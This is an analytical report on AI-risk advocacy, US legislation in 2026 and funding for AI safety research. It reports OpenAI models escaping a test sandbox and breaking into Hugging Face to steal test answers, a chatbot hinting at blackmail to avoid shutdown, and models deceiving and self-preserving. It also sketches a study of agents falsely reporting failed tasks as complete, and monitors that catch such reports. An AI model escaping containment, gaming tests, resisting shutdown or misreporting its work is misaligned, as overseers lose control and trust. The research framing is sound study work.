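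The people ControlAI briefed mostly lacked the power to grant its requests. Ministers control most of the time in the Commons, and lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and their allies over roughly the same period, compared with about one with ControlAI. Supporters also have their own aims. Baroness Berger, who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would include serious investment in British AI, which was not part of the statement.

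### Public talks

A talk reaches fewer powerful people, but it can introduce the subject to newcomers. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, put objections to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

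*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on an event attended by about 180 people, 89 of whom filled in a survey both before and after. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if its developers went largely unimpeded. The average estimate, using the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

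| How much people had heard before | Number | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The 12-point rise comes from nine people, who moved up by one range on average. The fall among experts comes from two people out of ten, and chance could easily explain it (p = 0.25). Kestin and Soares also waited until the end of the evening to ask people how much they had heard before. People who had just changed their minds may have been more willing to say they had known little, which would exaggerate the difference between newcomers and the rest.

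The audience had chosen to attend a talk with "Everyone Dies" in the title, and its average estimate was about 50% before Soares spoke. The median answer to a similar question among AI researchers in 2023 was 5%. The survey was anonymous, but Soares helped write the study, there was no control group, and nobody asked the audience again a month later.

One result is still encouraging for people who give such talks. At Harvard, most of those who changed their minds moved towards Soares, even though Kestin had gathered objections from colleagues and put them to him. By contrast, when AI Impacts printed counterarguments under its written arguments, three times as many people lowered their estimate as raised it. Being able to answer the objections may have helped Soares, but the two audiences were so different that this is only a guess.

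Kestin and Soares did not ask whether audience members took any action afterwards. A speaker could easily find out by ending with a request to do one thing, such as write to a named representative, and counting the letters. Without that, the measured result is a modest change in opinion among a few dozen people, most of whom were already worried.

### Paid work with video makers

ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views across all its videos in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with an established video maker received 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The newspaper does not give the price of either video. The Future of Life Institute, which also pays for videos about AI risk, has funded 30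 projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month.

The comparison shows that it is much easier to reach someone else's audience than to build one, but it reveals much less about persuasion. SciShow's subscribers watch it whatever the subject, and a view count does not show whether they stayed for the part about AI, believed it or remembered it. Views can also depend heavily on the title. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one about a test in which one of Anthropic's chatbots hinted at blackmail to stop people from switching it off, and it flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, because of a detail deep in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

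Messages to lawmakers are a better measure. By January 2026, more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States had sent over 160,000 messages through ControlAI's online tools. Even if all of these people had come from the two large videos, fewer than one view in 100 would have led someone to write. The true share must be lower, because ControlAI had worked on 14 videos and also found people in other ways.

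The messages seem to have won few signatures directly. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent over 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates led directly to between five and ten new supporters in Parliament. That is at least 1,000 emails per supporter, compared with about two meetings per supporter. The emails may also have helped in other ways, such as persuading lawmakers to accept meetings, but nobody has measured this. ControlAI could learn more by giving each video its own link and publishing what it paid per message sent.

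Video makers can also reach people who would never attend a talk about extinction. The Inquirer described an eight-week fellowship in California for about a dozen of them, seven of them women. Janet Oganah's audience for her videos about AI and work is about 70% female and spread across Africa, Britain and the United States. But sponsored video makers may not agree with the sponsor's message. Hank Green, whose programme ControlAI sponsored, told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. His viewers may trust him more for saying so, though they will get a weaker warning than the one ControlAI gives lawmakers.

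### Protest

Transformer reported that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office a month after PauseAI's London protest of about 300. Protests like these require little except volunteers' time, and no company has paused because of them. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, has said that people who really understand the issue tend not to like protesting.

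Opponents of one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected six times as many signatures as PauseAI had marchers. Signing is easier than marching, but the two groups also addressed different people. A local official has to decide about a particular site and can be voted out by the petitioners, whereas the marchers were addressing companies that could ignore them. However, blocking a data centre leaves its owner free to build elsewhere and does not affect how anyone tests or controls an AI system.

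Some activists think protests should be harder to ignore. Michaël Trazzi, frustrated by a small one-day protest, spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025. Activists for other causes have blocked roads. *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments in which people read about moderate or extreme protests. Extreme tactics, such as blocking traffic or damaging property, reduced support for the movement, largely because readers identified less with the protesters.

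In two later experiments, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found that people supported a moderate group more when a radical group in the same movement used extreme tactics, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

Insulate Britain, which blocked major British roads in 2021 to demand better home insulation, seems to fit both findings. The public disliked the blockades, and the group itself said it had failed. But Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that Social Change Lab credits the protests with making insulation a much more prominent issue, and that more moderate groups then won policy changes. Social Change Lab's links to disruptive climate protest give it a reason to prefer this account, and a case study can't show what the moderates would have achieved without the protests.

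The benefit also depends on the public telling the groups apart. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and forbids its members to break the law, but an OpenAI executive blamed the language of "doomers" in general.

### Working through experts or building a movement

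In a 2025 report, Social Change Lab described most AI safety advocacy as slow, led by experts and cut off from public energy. It thought social movements might suit a technology that changes fast and affects many parts of life. Cathy Rogers, a co-author, told Transformer that some specialists were "rude and dismissive" about involving the public and underestimated its ability to understand the subject.

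The specialists could point to results. Transformer credits work inside governments with shaping President Biden's 2023 order on AI and the testing rules in the European Union's AI law, and describes how the British institute recruited staff from leading laboratories. But President Trump revoked the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. This helps the case for a movement, because governments can more easily undo rules that few voters know about.

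Leicht argues that a movement would get stuck on a bad demand, and also thinks it could waste the field's existing advantages, which are respected experts and a public that vaguely favours regulation. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, expects allies from the wider opposition to AI to outnumber the specialists and bring mistaken beliefs, for example about the water use of data centres. Rogers accepts that a movement needs a common goal. Climate groups disagree about almost everything except the need to slow global warming, whereas striking screenwriters, neighbours of a data centre and researchers on loss of control share no such goal.

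Alex McCoy of Humans First, an American campaign group, replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that whoever organises voters will shape the result. Experts are also badly outspent. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives, claims to have raised $140 million.

The two sides disagree about what holds lawmakers back. Briefings should be enough if lawmakers don't know about the risk, but if they know and see no political reward for acting, they need pressure from voters. ControlAI's experience suggests that both are obstacles. Many lawmakers signed after a single meeting, so ignorance was part of the problem. More than 100 informed supporters then failed to get the government to act, which suggests that information was not enough.

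Having many supporters does not automatically put pressure on politicians. Greenpeace knocked on 50,000 doors before the 2024 British election and collected 223,737 pledges from voters, but its supporters sent candidates only 10,315 emails. Friends of the Earth did better with its Big Ask campaign because around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs in support of one bill while 10 to 20 staff lobbied Parliament. The bill was in the government's programme 18 months after the campaign's launch.

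Joseph Miller of PauseAI's British branch takes hope from the campaign against the slave trade, which also combined parliamentary work with popular support. That campaign took 20 years to get its first law. People who expect superintelligence within a few years expect to have less time, which gives them a reason to look for messengers who already have a large following. In February 2026 Soares and Yudkowsky, who had long regarded persuading the public as a distraction, met Senator Sanders at their institute in Berkeley. Sanders later co-sponsored a bill to ban superintelligence. He had distrusted the companies' power for years, so the meeting may have changed little, but he can reach more voters than any campaign group on AI risk.

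## Acting while attention is high: the United States in autumn 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, politicians, companies and their allies proposed about a dozen US federal measures on AI, including Senator Sanders's ban on superintelligence. AI risk had rarely had so much attention, yet by early December none of the measures on AI safety had become law. Two models from political science help to explain why. One describes how governments come to act on a problem, and the other describes how long the public stays interested in it.

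### Policy windows and the issue-attention cycle

John Kingdon based his theory of policy windows on interviews in the late 1970s with congressional staff, officials and lobbyists who worked on health and transport. He wanted to know why an idea can sit unused for years and then suddenly get a hearing. He concluded that three things develop more or less separately:

- **Problems.** Officials start to treat a bad condition as a problem they must deal with, usually because of a crisis, a worrying statistic or complaints about an existing programme.
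- **Proposals.** Specialists write and revise proposals for years, mostly out of public view. The ones that survive are workable, affordable and acceptable to enough politicians.
- **Politics.** The public mood shifts, interest groups gain or lose strength, and elections replace the people in charge.

A policy window opens when the problem or the politics changes. Someone then has to attach a proposal to the problem and get it to politicians willing to act. Advocates seldom have time to write one from scratch, and Kingdon found that they often have the solution first and wait for a problem that suits it. The window closes when officials feel they have dealt with the matter, when an attempt fails, when the event that opened it drops out of the news or when the people in office change. Some windows open on a schedule, such as at the start of a new Congress.

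The economist Anthony Downs described the course of public attention itself in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). His cycle has five stages.

1. Experts worry about a condition, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that they can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realise what a solution would cost, both in money and in what large groups would have to give up.
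4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, others feel threatened or bored, and a new issue usually takes over the news.
5. The problem gets only occasional bursts of attention, but agencies and programmes from the period of enthusiasm remain and often keep working.

Downs expected this cycle only for problems that hurt a minority, come from arrangements many people benefit from, and stop being exciting. Loss of control of AI fits the first two conditions, since it has not yet done widespread harm and many people use AI. The third is less certain, because AI systems escaping human control make good news stories.

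### From the Hugging Face intrusion to the election

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure how well the models could hack. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in its software and got out. They then guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Anthropic announced a similar escape within about a week.

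Members of the House introduced two bills on 23 July, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend work that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Also in July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

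On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade ends. *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) also quotes his accusation that the two companies were racing towards AI that improves itself. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left two months before his shares would have vested. By the time of that report, his post had over 115 million views.

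Congress reacted the next day. One Republican wanted a special session on AI, a Democrat wanted a new regulator modelled on those for nuclear power and aviation, and another wanted urgent talks with China, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were already working on a bill with the Republican majority leader, John Thune. People close to the bill negotiations said that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated them and that the bill might be ready within a week, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging a slower pace, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him.

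Opposition came almost as fast. On 14 September AI shares fell worldwide, and President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". He also suggested that he would not sign new rules, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The House had only a few working days left before the election, and on 16 September *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) judged the window for action before the election "essentially shut". That day Senator John Kennedy planned to ask the Senate to pass his own kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. By 29 September the talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled, which Cruz attributed to a lack of bipartisan agreement on the text, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

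Six companies agreed with Trump around the end of the month on voluntary principles that nobody can enforce. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). It would have let the government block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

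On 3 November the Democrats won both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. In one exit poll 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their choice, although the economy came first when voters had to name a single issue.

*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, lists many of the bills that the new Congress may take up. Most of them will have to be reintroduced, because bills that have not passed expire when a Congress ends in January.

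| Proposal | Main content | Introduced? | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Energy Department tests and approves advanced models before release | Yes, September 2025 | Sponsors pressed for a vote in September 2026; not law |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Audits, incident reports, emergency orders | Yes, July 2026 | Trahan rewriting it; not law |
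| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Developers must be able to shut systems down | Yes, July 2026 | Lieu plans to push it in 2027; not law |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's bill | Duty to take reasonable care, government audits | Still a draft on 29 September | Talks stalled before the election; not law |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | Standards for controlling AI agents | Announced 9 September | Still a proposal; not law |
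| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced AI | Yes, September, both houses | Not law |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Warner, Schatz, Kim) | Federal oversight of AI risk | Yes, before the election | Not law |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluation, blocking only through a court | Circulated privately | Company rewriting it |
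| Voluntary principles | Internal and external audits | Not a bill | Six companies accepted them; not enforceable |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (Capito and others) | Faster permits, protection from data centres' power costs | Yes, September | Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to take it forward |

PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* presents Senator Mark Warner's bill as the latest in a series. "Momentum" fairly describes the number of bills, but the only one in the table to win a large recorded vote was mainly about energy and protects voters from higher electricity bills.

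In early December lawmakers still had no clear consensus on which ideas to put in a final law, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). They had not decided whether federal rules should override state ones or whether to create a special committee on AI.

### How well the models fit

Kingdon's model accounts for most of this. The problem was vivid and there were plenty of proposals, but the political conditions for acting were missing. The September window closed within about a week, while attention was near its peak, because of the congressional calendar, a president who seemed likely to refuse to sign, and a disagreement over text. More public concern would not have changed the calendar.

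The proposals were also less ready than they looked. The Senate draft revived a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had first introduced in 2023, but in mid-September the negotiators were still arguing about what "reasonable" care meant, whether the government would have to go to court to block a model, and which state laws the bill would override. The answers would determine who gave up power to whom, and nobody had settled them in the three quiet years before, when there was more time and less to gain from a public fight.

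The voluntary principles probably came first because they needed no vote. Kingdon argues that a gesture like this can close a policy window, because officials feel they have done something. That may have happened with the president, who encouraged "self-policing", but there is little sign of it in Congress. Democrats kept promising legislation, and the senators blamed the delay on disagreement among themselves.

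The Democrats' victory in November changed the politics less than its size suggests. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats must win over at least four Republicans. To override a veto, they need two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even if no Democrats defect, that requires 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Most of these bills will therefore need Trump's signature to become law before 2029. He has said that he favours kill switches, so they have a better chance than a ban.

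Congress can also get around a veto by adding a clause to a bill that the president needs. After reports in late October that Nvidia's chief executive had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, members of both parties tried to use the annual defence bill to limit chip exports. They could move quickly because several export bills were already before Congress. House leaders from both parties supported the idea, and by 1 December lawmakers were circulating revised wording.

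Downs's cycle fits the first week well. Coxon posted on a Tuesday, and by the following Monday discussion had turned to falling shares and rules that Trump said would drive companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The energy bill also fits, since most voters would give up nothing under it.

The decline in interest that Downs's model predicts next had not begun by December. Voters had passed more than 40 local and state measures against data centres, Sanders was calling AI a national emergency on the Senate floor, and a new group called Irreplaceable had started a seven-figure campaign to halt frontier AI development. Three months is too short to refute the model, which sets no timetable. AI may also keep producing events that renew public alarm, which would give campaigners several periods of high attention to use. They can't count on that, but the possibility is a reason not to accept a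 bad bill merely because attention seems to be fading.

### Why this resignation and not the earlier ones

Others had left AI companies with warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, and put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who ran a safety team there, left in May 2024. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. All four were better known in the field than Coxon or held more senior posts.

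In the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares the reach of posts on X by Leike, Sharma and Coxon. Leike's had 6.1 million views, Sharma's had about 1 million in its first 48 hours, and Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Views count showings of a post, not people. Hinton spoke through a newspaper, so there is no comparable figure for him. Lichtenberg argues that the warning was much the same each time but the public had changed. Opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March 2026, just as Sharma left, and by September at least 71% opposed having one nearby. Coxon was therefore speaking to people who already distrusted the industry.

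Lichtenberg's argument has some merit, but it does not show that the people who opposed data centres were the ones who spread Coxon's post. Someone can oppose a nearby data centre without believing that AI might kill everyone. Opinion about data centres had changed, mostly because of electricity prices, but opinion about AI itself had hardly moved since February.

The best rival explanation is the escape of OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face incident. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks earlier warnings had little effect, but that this incident and an OpenAI breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics, made people more receptive. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also links the new tone to the incident and to similar escapes at Anthropic and Meta. However, most people in Engagious' August focus groups had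 not heard of the incident. Focus groups are small, but this makes it doubtful that the incident had made the general public more receptive to warnings. It had certainly done so for Congress and the press, who knew about it in July.

The open letter of July caused far less of a stir than Coxon did, even though its signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, data centres were already unpopular, and the incident was days or weeks old. So the two explanations, a hostile public and a fresh incident, are not enough even together. Something about Coxon's message, or luck, must also have mattered.

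Coxon's message did differ from the earlier ones, and Lichtenberg is wrong to call Leike's post "nearly identical". The letter asked for tools to pace development, which is hard to picture. Leike's best-known line, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", was a complaint about one company's priorities. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril from a series of crises, and Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* called his letter "painfully devoid of specifics". Coxon named the outcome, gave a date and attributed the belief to the people doing the work. Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic then confirmed it in public, including Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%.

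But Hinton had been clear too, and luck may explain a good deal. Lichtenberg raises this possibility, citing Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, who showed how a claim can come to seem more plausible just because people keep hearing it. Help from allies may also have mattered. Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts about whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profit groups. Coxon said he decided alone and asked friends in AI safety for advice afterwards, and that researchers at non-profits then spread his statements, according to *Τζέικομπ Κόξον* on the Greek site Newsit.

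One large success and four or five smaller ones are too few to separate these causes. Still, the evidence suggests that Coxon's post explains why so many politicians spoke in the same week, while the incident better explains what they asked for. Kill switches, controls on agents and incident reports are all ways to deal with a model escaping. Two of the main bills were already in Congress more than six weeks before Coxon resigned. Campaigners can't plan a post that 100 million people see, but they can have a bill ready when one appears.

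### What has to be ready beforehand

A draft bill should contain answers to the disputes that stopped the Senate talks or, for each dispute, at least a fallback that both sides have seen. A short version that can be added to a larger bill is also useful, as the export controls show.

The text should also cover the kind of event most likely to draw attention. The Hugging Face incident is a hard test for several of the proposals. The more capable of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) describes Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's proposal as requiring approval before deployment, which would not have stopped an internal test like this one. A kill switch works only if somebody notices the problem in time. OpenAI says its security team found the activity itself, but Hugging Face had already begun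 to contain the attack when the two companies made contact. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to covering such an incident, because it lets the commerce secretary restrict a model's development and internal use, and Trahan's revision would expand incident reporting.

**Sponsors.** The Senate draft stalled even though the majority leader, the chair of the relevant committee and a senior Democrat backed it. Powerful sponsors who agree on the subject can disagree on the text, so a campaigner should ask them to commit to specific clauses. Alliances also change with elections. By November Trahan was considering going ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. Two dozen House members from both parties have since formed a caucus on AI safety, which plans to assess each new incident and advise Congress on how to respond. The caucus is an obvious place to take a draft before the next incident.

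**Cost estimates.** The Congressional Budget Office normally estimates what a bill would cost the government only after a committee has approved it, which would have been far too late in September. The sponsors gave no figure, so the public's information about costs came from the president and the stock market. A reporting duty, at roughly $9 million a year, would have been easy to defend against talk of bankruptcy. A pause would have been harder to defend because it would cost the companies far more, and its supporters would have to argue that the danger justifies the cost.

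The proposals disagree about which agency should be responsible for AI risk. Hawley and Blumenthal's proposal would give the job to the Energy Department, the FRONTIER Act to the Commerce Department, the AI Kill Switch Act to the Homeland Security Department, and Sanders's proposal to a new agency. Each choice gives a different congressional committee a claim on the bill, which makes agreement harder. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee to coordinate Congress's work on AI, but some of the incoming committee chairs would not commit to it, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

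An agency that already has staff and legal powers can act without waiting for any of this. The Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad, and a week later it added seven Asian companies to its trade blacklist. The reports about Nvidia had appeared less than a month before. Officials had probably begun some of this work earlier, and the department's own record on chip exports was part of the scandal. But it already had licensing powers, a blacklist and people who knew how to write the rule. Testing models is a newer task. Before asking Congress to give it to an agency, a campaigner should ask the agency how many testers it has, how many it would need and how soon it could start.

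## Turning concern into funded research

A government can fund research without settling who may block a model, one of the questions that stopped the Senate's talks in September 2026. But before a fear can become a research project, somebody has to turn it into a question that one researcher could investigate and another could independently check.

### From a fear to a score

The fear that a model might deceive its developers raises several questions with measurable answers. How often does a model's report to its developers contradict the record of its work? Does that rate change when nothing in the task suggests a test? Can a second program catch the false reports? Does training reduce false reports, or only make them harder to catch?

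To test the question about reports, researchers could give an AI agent 500 programming tasks, each with a planted fault, such as a missing data file, that makes the task impossible to finish. The agent would write a report at the end of each task. Suppose that, according to the logs, the agent ran into the fault in 400 tasks, and that it mentioned the fault in 340 of those reports but described the work as complete in the other 60. The score would be 60/400, or 15%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

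The other 100 tasks don't count, because an agent that never opened the missing file may report success by mistake. The MASK benchmark, which researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published in 2025, also separates mistakes from dishonesty. They first asked a model neutral questions to see how it answered without pressure, then put it in a situation that gave it a reason to answer differently, and counted the contradictions. More capable models were more accurate but not more honest.

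Some of the 60 false reports could still be due to carelessness. To check, the researchers could add tasks in which the agent finds and repairs a fault, and would look good for reporting it. If it omits these repairs just as often, deception is a poor explanation. They should also make half of the tasks look like ordinary work, because a model may behave better when it can recognise a test.

Even with no false reports in 400 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75% (a rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of trials). At a million tasks a day, that would be up to 7,500 false reports.

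The question about catching false reports needs its own score, such as the share of false reports that a monitor flags while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of honest ones. The non-profit Apollo Research has a grant for related work on monitors that look for scheming in a system's outward behaviour, according to the *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

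### Calls, reviewers and grants

A funder usually asks for such work in a call for proposals, which sets out the questions, the size of the grants and the deadline. The Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute, pays for research on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. The institute's *Our priority research areas* reduces the subject to two challenges: stopping AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, and designing systems that don't try. The monitor in the example falls under the first challenge, and the false-report rate falls under the second.

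Narrower questions are easier to answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) invites research on several questions, including whether further training can improve a model's skill at defending computers while barely improving its skill at attacking them. A study could give a clear answer, even if that answer is no. The company, which makes AI models, offers up to $50,000 in credits on its own training service, so applicants still have to find funding for salaries elsewhere.

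Fast applications and decisions matter to researchers who depend on a series of grants. In its call *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, the Astralis Foundation offered about $10 million for policy work in countries other than the United States and China. It promised a first application that takes under an hour and a final decision within eight weeks.

Choosing between applicants is harder than attracting them. Oliver Habryka, who started the funding platform Lightcone Commons in 2026, points out that applicants have every reason to oversell themselves and that information about them is scattered. *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, by thezvi, describes how the platform's first round, of about $20 million, deals with these problems. Each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant showing how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding. The evaluators then take turns giving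 money to the applicant they think would do the most good with the next dollar, so a project stops receiving money once they think another could use it better. Donors choose which evaluators to follow, and evaluators earn 2% of the money that passes through them, which pays for their time but also rewards them for being popular with donors.

A grant has to cover computing as well as people, and ideally access to the right models. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, gives outside researchers a stipend, computing and mentors, and expects each to produce substantial work such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026), fellows get no access to OpenAI's internal systems. They can therefore study only the models OpenAI has released, but it never meant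 to release the more capable of the models that broke into Hugging Face.

### Where the money came from

The first sizeable research programme on AI risk followed public warnings in 2014 from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk that AI could threaten humanity. In January 2015 Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, and that July it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects out of nearly 300 applications. This took only six months, largely because no legislature had to agree.

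Alarm about AI in 2023 also led to research funding, though not much. That October, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with several foundations, announced the AI Safety Fund with just over $10 million. Apollo's grant came from a round that gave 11 recipients more than $5 million in total. At the second intergovernmental AI summit, in Seoul in May 2024, Britain announced a grants scheme for protecting infrastructure and public services from AI-related failures. The scheme led to 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, or £4 million at most, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*.

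The UK AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) introduced a fund of over £15 million on 30 July 2025, in a quiet month for AI risk and without any particular alarm preceding it. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes that the White House had called for similar funding a week earlier. The UK government presented the fund mainly as a way to remove lack of trust as a barrier to AI adoption. But the institute that runs it dates from 2023, so the earlier alarm had helped to create a body that could act when a good opportunity arose.

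By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports OpenAI's assurance that its money doesn't influence which projects are chosen. More than 800 teams had applied, according to Griffin (2026) in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, so about one in 13 succeeded.

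The department promised a second round for the summer of 2026. By August, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* listed the fund as closed and described a similar programme that year as "unlikely", though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The first round meets the test of committed money, but the second was only announced. Public concern about AI was at least as high when the second round slipped as when ministers promised it.

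Philanthropy pays for much more. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its published grants for AI safety in 2025 total roughly $400 million, including policy work and training as well as technical research. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, says it became interested in the subject about ten years ago, when most people found that weird.

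In November 2025 Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems. Eight months later, Redwood was one of the two main outside groups OpenAI brought in to analyse how its models had attacked Hugging Face (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Nobody could have built such a team in the weeks after the incident.

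In October 2026, Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to the non-profit LawZero, the biggest public commitment to a single research group and about six times the size of the Alignment Project. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, founded LawZero in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. He said he was responding to evidence that models deceive, cheat and try to preserve themselves, and he started with $30 million from donors, according to Fortune (2025). The timing of the government funding, a month after Coxon's resignation, suggests that the alarm helped, although governments rarely arrange such large sums that quickly.

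### Too few supervisors and too few donors

Funding can grow faster than the number of people who know how to use it. Todd estimates that thousands of people work full-time to reduce AI risks, while more than 100,000 work to advance AI. New researchers learn mostly by working with experienced ones, so the number of available supervisors limits growth. Suppose 200 people can supervise, each takes on three newcomers, and a third of the newcomers can supervise others after three years. The number of supervisors then doubles every three years, however much money is available.

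EA Funds, which makes grants in this area, expects the shortage to get worse, with a lot of philanthropic money and too few groups able to use it. It has therefore closed its Long-Term Future Fund and set up a new one to back young organisations. Coefficient Giving is also looking for founders, through its *Project Tailwind*. However, Todd thinks the bottleneck in technical work is shifting to engineering and operations. If he is right, experienced engineers and managers from other industries could relieve some of the shortage without years of apprenticeship.

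The small size of the field also makes independent review difficult. Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and LawZero is one of the project's grant recipients. Advisory boards don't always choose who receives grants, but overlaps like this will keep occurring in a field with few senior people.

There are even fewer donors. Published figures from the main philanthropic funders add up to about $550 million for AI safety in 2025, with some double counting, and Coefficient accounts for around 70% of that. If the couple who provide most of Coefficient's money changed their minds, many organisations would close.

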